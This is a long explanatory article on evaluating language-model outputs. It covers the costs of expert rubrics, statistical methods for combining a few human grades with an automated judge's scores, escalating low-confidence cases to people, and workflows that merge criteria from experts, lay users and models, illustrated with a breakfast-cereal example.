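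Low prices also make expert rubrics a better investment, because the evaluator can afford to grade more outputs with each one. A rubric that costs $42 to write adds $2.10 per output if the judge grades 20 outputs, and about 4 cents if it grades 1,000.

### Which evaluations scale badly?

Time and spending grow fastest when experts must write new criteria for every prompt. Expanding *ResearchRubrics* to 1,000 questions at the same rate per question would take nearly 28,000 hours in total, or about 14 years of full-time work for one person.

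Prompt-specific rubrics are hardest to justify when an evaluator wants to grade real conversations, because almost every user asks something different and gets one answer. Writing such a rubric takes 25 minutes and replaces only five minutes of grading. A general rubric can save time because it is reused across prompts. Even if an expert took ten hours to write one, saving five minutes per output would make up that time after 120 outputs. The evaluator would save money but miss some of what each prompt requires.

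Rubrics also lose value when they go out of date. If medical guidelines or tax rules change every year, a rubric based on them has to justify its cost within that year. A rubric can also stop being useful when models improve so much that nearly every output passes. Some of Shah and colleagues' clinicians already had trouble writing rubrics that separated the best note from the worst, and one described looking for "a distinction without meaningful difference."

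Comparative judgment has the opposite cost pattern. A new prompt needs no rubric, but every new model needs another round of expert comparisons.

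## How should a limited number of human grades be used?

People should grade a sample that covers the whole range of the judge's scores, and the evaluator should calculate the result from their grades, not the judge's. This takes only simple arithmetic, and more elaborate methods often improve on it only slightly. It estimates an average, such as the share of answers that are good enough. If the goal is instead to decide whether a particular answer is good enough, a person should decide the cases where the judge's confidence is low.

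### Why the judge and a small sample both fall short

Suppose a company has 1,000 answers to nutrition questions and wants to know how many of them a dietitian would pass. An automated judge has given every answer a score between 0 and 1, and the dietitian has time to grade 100. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

The judge's scores average 0.765, but the dietitian would pass only 67% of the answers. Collecting more of the judge's scores wouldn't help, because it would score the next 100,000 answers too high by just as much. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) calculated 95% confidence intervals from a judge's raw scores. Such intervals should contain the true value 95% of the time, but in 50 repeated runs, none of them did.

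A judge can also rank models in the wrong order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* for yes/no questions where the judge's own answers serve as the key. If every model correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some that the judge gets wrong, the ranking is exactly reversed, because better models disagree with the judge more often.

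The dietitian's grades don't have this bias, but 100 of them leave a lot to luck. If the dietitian picks the answers at random, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) is

√(0.67 × 0.33 / 100) = 0.047

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, from roughly 58% to 76%. A new version of the product that was five points better could easily look worse. Halving the standard error would take four times as many grades.

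### The stratified human mean

The stratified human mean uses the judge's scores to choose which answers people grade, but only the human grades enter the result:

1. Sort the outputs by the judge's score and divide them into groups.
2. Give each group a share of the human grades in proportion to its size.
3. Pick outputs at random within each group and have people grade them.
4. Average the human grades in each group, multiply each average by the group's share of all outputs, and add up the results.

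| Judge's score | Answers | Human grades | Passed | Share passed | Share of all answers × share passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 50 | 45 | 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| Middle | 300 | 30 | 18 | 0.6 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
| Low | 200 | 20 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |

The estimate is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.67.

Grouping helps because an ordinary random sample might contain 60 answers from the high group instead of 50, which would make the product look better than it is. Fixing the number of answers from each group leaves only the random variation within groups. The standard error falls to 0.039, and the squared error falls by about a third. The dietitian would have had to grade 148 randomly chosen answers to get the same precision.

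The judge's leniency does no harm here, since its scores are used only to sort the answers into groups. Even if the scores were meaningless, the groups would be random, and the result would be about as good as one from an ordinary random sample.

In October 2026, *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues) tested this on four collections of outputs that people had already graded in full. Three collections record which of two answers people preferred. In the fourth, AttributedQA, people checked whether the cited evidence supported the answers of 19 question-answering systems. The researchers revealed only a quarter of the human grades and compared the resulting estimates with the results from all the grades.

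On the preference data, dividing the outputs into ten groups by judge score reduced the average squared error by 7% to 38%, depending on the collection and the judge. The error fell by two thirds for one of the question-answering systems. The gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled the judge's scores at random, so it came from information about the outputs in the judge's scores.

They suggest five to ten groups, and fewer if there are few grades. One collection had four types of task, so ten groups for each type made 40. With a budget of 100 grades, 30 of those groups got only two grades each, and five groups per type worked better.

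### Correcting the judge's average

Prediction-powered inference starts from the judge's average instead and corrects it by the error that people find in a sample:

estimate = judge's average over all outputs + average of (human grade − judge's score) over the graded outputs

Suppose the judge gives every answer in the high group 0.95, every answer in the middle group 0.70 and every answer in the low group 0.40, for an average of 0.765. The dietitian grades 100 answers drawn at random from all the answers, and happens to get 60 from the high group, 25 from the middle and 15 from the low. They pass 72 of them, so the human grades alone would give an estimate of 0.72. The judge's scores for the same 100 answers average 0.805, which is 0.085 higher than the dietitian's pass rate. Subtracting 0.085 from 0.765 gives 0.68, much closer to the true 0.67.

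The correction works even if the judge is badly biased, because the same bias appears in both parts of the formula and cancels out. A judge whose scores have little to do with the human grades can still add noise. A later version of the method, PPI++, therefore multiplies every judge score in the formula by a weight. A weight of 0 gives the average human grade, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. The evaluator estimates the best weight from the graded sample. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) similarly uses only the human grades when the judge is too inaccurate.

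In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) estimated what share of the top four results in Amazon product search were relevant. With 30 human-graded searches, the standard error was 4.45 percentage points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments of 60,000 other searches reduced it to 3.50, the same as using about 49 human-graded searches alone.

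The judge scores cost $946, which is a lot for a gain equivalent to 19 more human grades. But judging only 3,000 searches gave nearly the same standard error and would have cost about $47 at the same rate. Beyond roughly 100 judge scores per human grade, almost all the remaining error comes from the small human sample.

#### Does correction help after grouping?

The correction adds little if the evaluator has already grouped the outputs. In the example, a sample with 50, 30 and 20 answers from the three groups has the same average judge score as the full set, so the correction changes nothing. Real scores vary a bit within each group, so the correction still has a small effect.

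Liu and colleagues found that after they had divided the outputs into ten score groups, the best possible correction reduced squared error by only a further 1.00% to 5.27%. They could find the best correction only because they had every human grade. When they estimated its strength separately for each group from the sampled grades, as an evaluator would have to, squared error on the preference data rose by 3% to 9%. Without the groups, the same correction had reduced it by 5% to 38%, almost exactly as much as grouping does. The two methods use the same information, so an evaluator needs only one of them.

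Grouping is simpler if nobody has graded anything yet. Correction is useful when people have already graded a random sample and the judge's scores arrive later.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that aims to make better use of very few human grades. It estimates how often the judge flags real failures and how often it mistakenly flags good outputs, and keeps both rates within limits that the graded sample makes plausible. This can introduce a small bias but reduces noise. The squared error was up to about 9% lower than with competing methods, and up to about 30% lower when the method also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest with few human grades.

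### Should some groups get more human grades?

In principle, people should grade more outputs from groups where their grades vary more. The best number for each group is proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its human grades, a rule known as Neyman allocation. In the nutrition example, following this rule would move about ten grades from the high group to the middle one, for a split of 40, 39 and 21, and reduce the squared error by less than 5%.

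The gain can be larger elsewhere, but nobody knows how much the human grades vary until people have given them. Liu and colleagues tried using the judge's uncertainty as a guide. This reduced the error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, by as much as 49.5%, but increased it by 71.7% for one system. The judge had scored the answers in that system's top group at almost 1, so the rule cut the group's human grades from 25 to five, although people accepted only 77% of those answers.

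Another option is to spend part of the budget on a pilot, a first round of human grades that shows where verdicts vary. Liu and colleagues got good estimates from a compromise between a pilot-based split and one based on the judge's uncertainty. The compromise beat the judge-based split for 17 of the 19 systems, but its 95% intervals were too narrow and contained the true value only 88.09% to 93.54% of the time. With a purely pilot-based split, coverage fell as low as 75%.

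The problem arises partly because the evaluator has to estimate the interval's width from a few grades per group and usually underestimates it. The pilot can also bias the result. Suppose every pilot answer in a group passes by luck. The group then looks uniform and gets few further grades, so the lucky passes keep a large influence on its average. If the pilot had turned up some failures, the group would have received more grades, which would have diluted the effect of those failures.

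A more accurate estimate for each system doesn't guarantee a better choice between systems. With 100 grades per system, the split based on the judge's uncertainty led to the wrong winner among the 19 systems in 14.21% of trials, compared with 10.10% for the proportional split. The choice depends on the error in the estimated difference between two systems, which is smaller when their errors go in the same direction. This is more likely when people grade the systems' answers to the same questions.

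### Dividing a budget between people and judges

In the cases so far, the judge has already scored every output. If the evaluator can still choose how many outputs to generate and score, the budget must be split between cheap judge grades and costly human grades. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives the best split for prediction-powered inference.

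Let N be the number of outputs that the judge scores and n the number that people also grade. The judge costs j per output and people cost h. V is the variance of the human grades, and M is the average squared difference between a human grade and the judge's score. Then

squared error = (V − M)/N + M/n

cost = N × j + n × h

Doubling both N and n doubles the cost and halves the squared error. The product of the two therefore depends only on r = n/N, the share of outputs that people grade, and the best r is the one that makes this product smallest:

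squared error × cost = (V − M) × j + M × h + (V − M) × h × r + M × j / r

The first two terms don't contain r. The third grows as people grade a larger share, and the fourth shrinks. Multiplied together, those two give a constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. Setting them equal and solving for r gives the square-root rule:

r = √((j / h) × M / (V − M))

In the nutrition example, V is 0.221 and M is 0.161. At the costs from the earlier comparison, 27 cents for the judge and $8.33 for a dietitian, the dietitian should grade about 30% of the answers. With a much better judge, whose M was only 0.04, the dietitian would need to grade about 8%. Because of the square root, a judge at a quarter of the price only halves the share that people should grade.

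The savings also depend on the quality of the judge. For the same accuracy, the first judge saves about 10% of the budget compared with paying only the dietitian, and the better one saves about 65%. If M is nearly as large as V, the judge isn't worth using. The evaluator has to know V and M to apply the rule, though, and for a new product must either guess them from an older one or pay for a pilot.

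Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive a version in which people grade a larger share of some kinds of outputs than others. If the judge's expected squared error is four times as high on one kind of question, people should grade twice the share of those answers, up to all of them. This helps when some questions are much harder to judge than others and the evaluator can tell which.

That is hard to do in practice. Liu and colleagues tested RobustASI, a related method that chooses individual outputs for people to grade. It had lower error than the same method with randomly chosen outputs for 18 of the 19 question-answering systems, but lower error than the stratified human mean for only four. It also used more human grades than intended in about 48% of runs.

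#### Several judges at different prices

*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several judges. Its method, MultiPPI, uses a small first sample to estimate how the judges' scores relate to each other and to the best grades, then calculates how many outputs each judge, or combination of judges, should score. For example, a cheap model might score every output, a more expensive model might score some of them to measure the cheap model's error, and people might grade a few to measure the expensive model's error. The method relies mostly on the cheap judges when the budget is small and adds better ones as it grows.

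#### A test without people

Landesberg and Narayan also derive a square-root rule for budgets, and they tested how few costly grades an evaluation needs. They used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models, and answers from five setups of Llama models. GPT-4.1 nano scored every answer. They used a small share of answers that also had costlier grades to learn how the two sets of scores corresponded, then converted the remaining GPT-4.1 nano scores to match.

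With costly grades for 5% of the answers, the method put 99% of the pairs of setups in the right order at a fourteenth of the full cost. Averaged over all sample sizes and shares of answers with costly grades, it ordered 94% of the pairs correctly, compared with 91% for the judge's unconverted scores. So the judge's scores already put the setups mostly in the right order, and the conversion mainly corrected the level of the scores.

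However, the costly "oracle" grades came from GPT-5, not people. The result shows that a cheap OpenAI model can stand in for an expensive one. Two models from the same company probably agree more often than a model and a dietitian do, so an evaluator shouldn't expect human grades for 5% of outputs to work as well.

A conversion learned for one model can be wrong for the next, whoever does the grading. Landesberg and Narayan learned theirs on one setup and checked it on the other four. It worked for three, but for the fourth, which had instructions to be unhelpful, its scores were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. They recommend checking the conversion against 50 to 200 costly grades for each new model.

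### How many human grades can a judge save?

At the frontier, where the model under evaluation may be better than the judge, a judge can at best make each human grade count twice. Dorner and colleagues prove this for pass/fail grades and randomly chosen outputs. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, then n human grades are worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

grades, however many outputs the judge scores. This applies to any method without bias, not just prediction-powered inference. They also show that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers are, as long as the judge is right at least half the time. The formula then gives at most 2n.

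Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly, so each makes ten mistakes. Even if the judge fails all ten wrong answers, it must also fail ten correct ones, so half of its fails are false. In this case, 100 human grades combined with the judge's verdicts are as informative as 180 human grades alone. If the judge instead passes five wrong answers and fails five correct ones, the combination is only as informative as about 125 human grades.

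High agreement doesn't guarantee that fewer human grades are needed, either. The hypothetical judge described earlier agreed with a dietitian on 88 of 100 answers, but its verdicts had a correlation of only 0.27 with the dietitian's. Using it would therefore make 100 human grades about as informative as 108 without it.

In experiments with existing tests, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when the best models of 2024 judged a much weaker one. Dorner and colleagues also report that the gain rarely exceeded 50% in earlier studies. The same limit applies to lay graders who stand in for experts, if they are right no more often than the model.

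The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering. An expert's rubric can make it so, because a judge can check a value against a criterion that states it, without having to work it out. In the professional tasks described earlier, GPT-6 Luna disagreed with experts on fewer than 4% of such criteria, while the models it judged probably failed more than that. A good rubric could therefore save more human grades than any statistical method, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

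### Deciding single cases

Knowing that a model judge passes too many answers is enough to correct an average, but not to decide whether to show a particular answer to a patient, because the evaluator may not know which answers were wrongly passed. For decisions about single answers, the usual approach is to accept the verdict when the judge is confident and ask a person otherwise.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, do this with a guarantee. The judge's task is to choose the better of two outputs:

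1. People choose the better output in about 500 pairs.
2. The judge chooses too, and the method measures its confidence. It shows the judge examples of several people's choices and has it imitate each person in turn. If the imitations disagree, the confidence is low.
3. The method sets a very high confidence threshold, looks at the pairs above it, and calculates the highest disagreement rate with people that is still plausible.
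4. It lowers the threshold step by step and stops before that rate exceeds the evaluator's limit.
5. For new pairs, the judge decides only if its confidence is above the threshold. Otherwise a stronger model tries, with a threshold of its own. If no model is confident enough, the pair is left for a person.

The third step accounts for sampling error. Suppose 200 graded pairs are above a threshold, and the judge disagrees with people on 20 of them. The observed disagreement rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 13%. The threshold is therefore acceptable for an evaluator who tolerates 15% disagreement, but not for one who tolerates only 10%.

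The method guarantees that the judges will agree with people on at least a chosen share of the pairs they decide, such as 85%. The evaluator also chooses how certain this guarantee should be, such as 90%. On Chatbot Arena data, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of pairs when it had to decide all of them. With a target of 85%, the method decided 63.2% of pairs and reached the target in 91.0% of 1,000 trials.

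This saves work only on a large scale. With 1,000 pairs, people would have to decide about 370 that the judges left open, on top of the 500 they already graded. With 100,000 pairs, they would have to decide about 37,000. The pairs left open also tend to be hard for people. Human graders agreed with the majority choice 81.5% of the time on those pairs, compared with 90.2% on the rest, so one person's decision may not settle them.

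#### Confident errors

The method fails when the judge is confident and wrong. Jung and colleagues found that two common measures, the probability a model gives its answer and the confidence it states when asked, overestimated how often people would agree with the model. *SCOPE* (2026), a newer method that lets the user set an error limit, is motivated by the same observation.

If confident errors are common, they show up among the 500 graded pairs, and the threshold rises until the judge decides very little, which wastes effort but does no harm. Rare errors are more dangerous. If the judge confidently prefers advice that would trigger an allergy in one of every 1,000 pairs, there is a 61% chance that none of the 500 graded pairs contains such a case, and the threshold then does nothing to prevent the error. The guarantee still holds because it covers the average over all decided pairs and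 weights all mistakes equally, however dangerous they are.

An evaluator can have a person grade every answer that mentions an allergy, however confident the judge is. People should also check a random sample of the judge's high-confidence verdicts.

The guarantee also requires new pairs to resemble the graded ones. Jung and colleagues tested the method on outputs from models absent from the graded pairs, and it still met its targets more than 90% of the time. They did not test a change of subject, such as from general chat to nutrition.

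The cases that the judges decide shouldn't be used to estimate an average. Dorner and colleagues warn that if a judge skips cases more often for some models than for others, comparisons based on the remaining cases will be biased. A model that makes obvious mistakes on easy questions and subtle mistakes on hard ones could look much better or worse depending on which questions the judge skips.

### Why statistics can't fix the criteria

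All these methods estimate the grades that people would have given if they had graded everything. If people grade against the wrong criteria, the methods will precisely estimate those flawed grades. In RubricBench, for example, one generated rubric gave credit for an invented interest rate. People who carefully graded a thousand outputs against that rubric would still favor the invented rate, and so would a judge corrected with their grades.

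Mistakes by the graders have the same effect. In the study of emotional support, lay raters missed many endorsements. Using their grades to correct a judge that had detected every endorsement would make the result worse, because the correction treats every difference from the human grade as the judge's error.

The 95% interval for the stratified sample of nutrition answers, about 59% to 75%, covers only the chance variation in which 100 answers the dietitian graded. It doesn't account for gaps in the rubric, so if the rubric has no criterion on allergies, the share of answers that are safe to follow could be well below 59%.

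## How can the three sources be combined in one workflow?

Experts can set the standards before anyone sees an output, models can add routine checks and sharpen the wording, and lay users can add criteria for what they need when they try the product. Szymanski and colleagues proposed this division of work in the CHI study but had not tested it as a whole when they published it. Their guidelines also leave out some practical steps, such as merging overlapping criteria and choosing between conflicting ones. Studies of product teams and of rubric generation partly address these gaps.

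### The five guidelines

1. Domain experts write criteria from the prompt, before they see any outputs.
2. If there is money for it, experts return to review outputs slowly and diagnose what is wrong.
3. Lay users contribute criteria while they test the product.
4. Models write routine checks from the prompt.
5. Models help people turn vague wishes into statements that a grader can test.

The first guideline keeps the outputs from influencing the experts' standards. The resulting rubric can guide human graders or serve as the reference for checking an automated judge. Szymanski and colleagues compare this to software engineering, where clients state requirements independently of how the system performs. But people can't foresee everything, as EvalGen's users found. In *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024), eight practitioners set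 up an automated judge to compare news headlines written by models. One struggled because the tool asked for criteria before showing any headlines. The participants were data scientists and engineers, so an experienced editor might have found this easier.

Szymanski and colleagues base the second guideline, the most expensive of the five, on the design researcher Don Norman's distinction between quick, experiential thinking and slow, reflective thinking. Speed isn't always harmful, since the lawyers in JudgmentBench did better with quick comparisons than with rubrics, though length swayed them.

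Lay users can safely write criteria after reading outputs because their job is to react to what they read, not to defend a professional standard. They also notice things that developers don't. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners who build products with language models. One recalled tests in which technical staff thought they had seen a bug but the user was delighted with the response. A delighted user may still have received a wrong answer, though, and usability tests tend to come late, when changes are expensive.

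A model is well suited to writing routine checks because they follow directly from the request. In the cereal prompt, the user asks about health benefits, allergens, dietary restrictions and substitutes, and a model can turn these into four checks in seconds. The model should write the checks without seeing any outputs, or it may copy their features into the criteria. A model also turns unreasonable requests into checks, as with the impossible database converter in RubricBench, so someone should first confirm that a good answer would do what the user asks.

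The fifth guideline addresses a problem that Szymanski and colleagues saw in their interviews, where people knew what they liked but had trouble writing it as a testable statement. Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues saw the same problem in *MetricMate*, when six people, mostly software engineers, reviewed 50 exchanges with a hospital intake chatbot. One participant objected to a response containing "it sucks" but could say little more than that responses should not be like that. In their tool, users sort outputs into groups, and a model suggests criteria that might explain the grouping. It can also break a broad criterion into smaller ones, such as dividing "friendliness" into the use of greetings and a friendly tone.

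When a model rewords a person's wish as a criterion, it can settle a disagreement without anyone noticing. One of the six participants thought sympathetic small talk wasted the patient's time, while two others saw it as empathy. If a model suggests "Expresses sympathy before asking questions", that wording favors the second view. The person whose wish it was should therefore approve the new wording. Szymanski and colleagues would also leave some criteria broad, because participants sometimes kept them vague on purpose to mark points that needed discussion.

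### Other orders of work

Many teams instead start with criteria drafted by a model. In *How Far Are We?* (2026), a test of mathematical modeling, a language model writes criteria for each of seven stages of the work, and experts refine the model's instructions only when necessary. Experts have more control in *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), a test of medical consultations. Three experts vote separately on each drafted criterion, which is kept if at least two approve it. This keeps one expert's personal opinion out of the rubric, but voting can't add criteria that are missing from the draft.

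In other projects, such as HealthBench, experts write all the criteria and a model only grades. Chen and colleagues call the cost of this approach prohibitive and see it as the main reason to automate the writing. Experts can also compare outputs first and then derive criteria from their reasons. The hospital chatbot exercise supports this order, since participants could spot bad responses more easily than they could explain why they were bad.

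| Order of work | What the evaluator gains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Staged: experts, models and lay users write criteria at different points | Facts, routine requirements and usability all receive attention, and outputs don't influence the experts' first criteria | It takes the most coordination, and the criteria may overlap or conflict |
| A model drafts and people edit | Work starts quickly, and experts don't face a blank page | Experts may accept the draft's approach and overlook what it lacks |
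| Experts write and a model grades | Professional standards apply to thousands of outputs | Writing is expensive, the judge may misread criteria, and nobody asks users what they understand |
| Experts compare first and criteria follow | The rubric can draw on judgments that experts find hard to put into words | The outputs shape the standards, and choices may reflect length |

Experts can also contribute without writing criteria. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), experts comment on a model's answer and the model rewrites it, for as many rounds as needed. The result is a good example answer, which a model could then divide into a checklist, as in the study of business school cases.

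If a missing warning could hurt someone, it makes sense to pay experts to write the criteria first, because omissions are the fault most likely to go unnoticed in the other orders. For a matter of style that nobody can define, starting by comparing outputs is more promising.

### How a real team involved its experts

The most detailed field evidence comes from the 12-week study of the university team building a chatbot that advises instructors. One researcher joined the team in summer 2025 and observed about 71 hours of its work. Szymanski and colleagues describe three roles for experts: supplying examples of good advice, improving criteria and grading responses.

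To collect examples, the team built a simulated instructor that asked for teaching advice, and 18 experts wrote replies. This produced more than 130 conversations. The questions became repetitive, and one expert could manage only 15 to 20 minutes at a time.

The team refined the criteria in three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts, for a total of about nine hours of expert time. The experts first heard how an automated judge would use the criteria, then edited the developers' draft. They then compared the chatbot's responses with the judge's scores and tried the chatbot themselves. Where they disagreed with the judge, they clarified the questions it had to answer, adjusted the numerical scales and added context.

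Several experts found the task confusing. They kept thinking about what they wanted from the chatbot, when their job was to improve the criteria that another model would use to grade it. One wanted to see the criteria beforehand, and another suggested editing the wording live and watching the scores change.

Expert grading went worse. Experts had to read an entire conversation, decide which criteria applied, give a rating and justify it. The team found this too tedious and had the developers grade instead, reasoning that the developers had learned in the workshops how experts would judge. The team then tried different instructions for the automated judge until its rankings came closer to those of the experts and developers.

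This is the weakest point in the process, because the developers had turned to experts for knowledge they lacked, and now their own grades helped set the standard for the judge. A few new grades from experts would have shown whether the developers' confidence was justified. The judge's scores could also change when the developers added something else to its instructions.

The study doesn't test the five guidelines, because the developers' draft came before the experts' own ideas. But it suggests that slow expert review is the step most likely to be dropped when time is short. Asking experts to check one criterion on a few short excerpts might be more realistic than asking them to grade whole conversations.

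Recruiting may also be harder for a company. The experts trusted their university and said they would be less comfortable contributing to a commercial product. Despite that trust, one joked uneasily about giving "tips and tricks" to a system that might take their job.

### What practitioners say about combining sources

Most product teams already combine sources, often without a plan. Of the 19 practitioners that van der Maden and colleagues interviewed, 17 collected feedback from users and 15 worked with domain experts, usually throughout development. Twelve began with informal tests they called "vibe checks." Only three were actively using automated judges, but the number is probably higher now, since the interviews took place in early 2025.

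Ten of the practitioners had trouble agreeing with colleagues on what to evaluate. One called a meeting to define terms and discovered that the designers and product managers were talking about user experience, while the engineers meant something else. The group settled on checking whether answers were grounded in the customer's documents, mainly because people rejected that option least. A measure chosen this way may miss what users care about.

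An even more common problem, which 17 of the 19 described, was not knowing what to do with the results. A low score doesn't show whether to change the prompt, the search component or the model. One practitioner asked colleagues what they would do about a score of 0.5, and the only answer was to monitor the trend. Another avoided this problem by linking every test to a stated requirement, so a failed test showed which requirement the product didn't meet. Yes/no criteria have the same advantage if the team reports each one separately.

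The practitioners in the headline study also wanted results for each criterion instead of a single win rate. Pan and colleagues found that they usually dealt with accuracy first and style later, which fits a workflow where experts come before lay users. They also suggested trying a judge on a small part of the data before paying to run it on all of it.

### Merging overlapping criteria

When several sources contribute criteria, some will be nearly the same. Keeping both versions of a criterion counts that quality twice in the score, but merging too many criteria removes useful differences between them.

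The clearest test of merging is in *Many Voices, One Reward*, where one model plays five roles: user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. Each role writes a short list of criteria and gives each criterion a weight from 1 to 3. The researchers pooled the lists and removed only criteria with identical wording. They also tried having a model merge similar criteria and delete conflicting ones. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B on two tests, in which the rubric had to score correct answers above wrong ones:

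| Rubric | RewardBench-2 | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Best single role | 37.8% | 44.8% |
| One general list, generated five times and pooled | 43.9% | 45.1% |
| Five roles, pooled | 51.2% | 55.1% |
| Five roles, merged by a model | 46.2% | 47.1% |

Using different roles helped more than asking the same question five times, so the gain didn't come just from having more criteria. Much of the gain was lost when a model merged the criteria. The researchers suggest that when several roles ask for the same thing, it is probably important and deserves the extra weight that repetition gives it. But the model also deleted conflicting criteria, and the experiment can't separate the effect of those deletions from the effect of removing repetition. A shorter rubric also produces more ties, which count as wrong on RewardBench-2. The roles were all simulated, and criteria from real dietitians and shoppers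 might overlap less or conflict more.

Selecting criteria can work better than pooling them all. When Tkachenko and colleagues pooled all five of Rubricon's first drafts, the rubrics grew from about 21 criteria to 103, and their correlation with expert rubrics rose from 0.364 to 0.402. Rubricon's finished rubrics, made by selectively adding and removing criteria, had a higher correlation and only 32 criteria.

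A model can also merge two rubrics after checking each criterion against the prompt, as in *RubricHub* (2026). However, wording can be a poor guide to whether criteria overlap. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026) ran a model five times to propose criteria, scored 4,210 pieces of feedback on every criterion, and grouped the criteria that gave similar scores. All five runs proposed a criterion called "Clarity," but four of these gave scores similar to those from criteria about whether the feedback was actionable, and only one measured something separate.

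Grouping criteria by their scores can merge ones that measure different things. If every answer either calls a cereal sugary and suggests a substitute or does neither, the two criteria will get identical scores, but the next version of the AI product might do one without the other. It is safer to merge two criteria only if no realistic answer could pass one and fail the other.

### Settling conflicts

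There is little evidence on how to settle conflicts between sources. In Gebreegziabher and colleagues' interviews for MetricMate, participants suggested ranking conflicting criteria by priority, and one wanted safety alone to determine the priority in high-stakes situations. The participants were describing preferences and had not tested this approach.

When criteria conflict, a sensible rule would be to let experts decide questions of fact and safety and let lay users decide whether they understand the answer, because that is what each group knows. Models can point out conflicts but shouldn't settle them. Asking why each person wants a criterion often resolves the conflict, because a different wording can satisfy both people.

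### The cereal question from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to compare two versions of a food assistant and collects 100 answers to the cereal question from each. The user wants less added sugar, more fiber and a quick breakfast. One serving has 24% of the daily value for added sugar, according to the label. Some of the criteria below come from the CHI study, but the rest of the example is invented.

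Two dietitians start separately with only the prompt and the label. Both write that the answer must call the cereal high in added sugar. One adds that any cereal the answer recommends should have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fiber and for protein. The other writes "Takes allergies seriously." A model suggests more testable versions, and that dietitian chooses "Asks about nut allergies before recommending a cereal with nuts." Given only the prompt, the model also writes that the answer should name the cereal's allergens and suggest a substitute.

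Five customers then try the assistant in a usability test that the company had already planned. They want to know right away whether to buy the cereal, and they want a substitute that tastes just as sweet. Two of them don't understand the term "glycemic index."

The dietitians' criteria on sugar are duplicates, so the team keeps one. The two criteria on substitutes each miss a failure that the other catches. The model's criterion passes an answer that suggests a sugary substitute, and the dietitian's passes an answer that suggests none, because that answer recommends no cereal that breaks the limits. The team combines them into one criterion that requires at least one substitute and applies the limits to every cereal recommended.

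The customers' wish for an equally sweet cereal conflicts with the dietitian's sugar limit. The limit stays because it concerns the user's blood sugar. But the customers' real concern is that they won't enjoy the healthier cereal, and the answer can address that by suggesting berries or cinnamon. The customers decide whether the answer should use the term "glycemic index," since it depends on whether they understand it.

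| Criterion | Source | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the cereal is high in added sugar | Both dietitians | Veto |
| Asks about nut allergies before recommending a cereal with nuts | Dietitian, reworded with a model | Veto |
| Recommends at least one substitute, and only cereals within the limits | Dietitian and model | 4 |
| Names the allergens on the label | Model | 2 |
| Says in the first two sentences whether the cereal is a good choice | Customers | 2 |
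| Suggests a way to sweeten the substitute without added sugar | Customers, revised with a dietitian | 1 |
| Explains any technical terms it uses | Customers | 1 |

A veto works like the gate for essential criteria, so an answer that calls the sugar content moderate scores zero even if it otherwise earns all 10 points.

Vetoes should be few because a single mistake by the judge can give a good answer a zero. If the judge wrongly fails 5% of good answers on each veto, and these mistakes are independent, two vetoes give about 10% of good answers a zero, and five give about 23% a zero. The team therefore reserves vetoes for faults that both dietitians consider unacceptable, whatever else the answer gets right.

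Next, the team checks the judge, which receives the nutrition label along with each answer. A dietitian grades 40 of the 200 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts or knowing which version produced each answer. If only 5% of answers fail the nut criterion, this sample will contain about two failures, which is too few to show how often the judge misses them. So the team also writes 20 answers that fail the criterion. Even if the judge catches all 20, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 14%, so a person reads every answer that recommends a cereal with nuts.

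The dietitian also reads a few high-scoring answers slowly, looking for faults that the rubric doesn't cover. Some call the sugar content "likely high," although the label shows that it is high. This is a weakness but doesn't deserve a zero, so the dietitian adds a small criterion against unnecessary hedging instead of tightening the veto.

Finally, the team avoids collecting scores that nobody acts on by agreeing in advance on what will trigger a change:

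| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| An answer fails a veto | A dietitian reads it, and the company delays the release if the failure is real |
| The judge and the dietitian disagree on more than 10% of verdicts for one criterion | The team rewrites the criterion or has people grade it |
| Nearly every answer passes a criterion | The team keeps it as a safeguard but stops using it to compare versions |
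| Two customers have the same problem, and no criterion covers it | The team adds a criterion and grades all the answers on it |
| The recipe or the dietary guidelines change | A dietitian updates the facts and limits |
| The company switches to a new model | A dietitian reads new answers, and the team checks the judge again |
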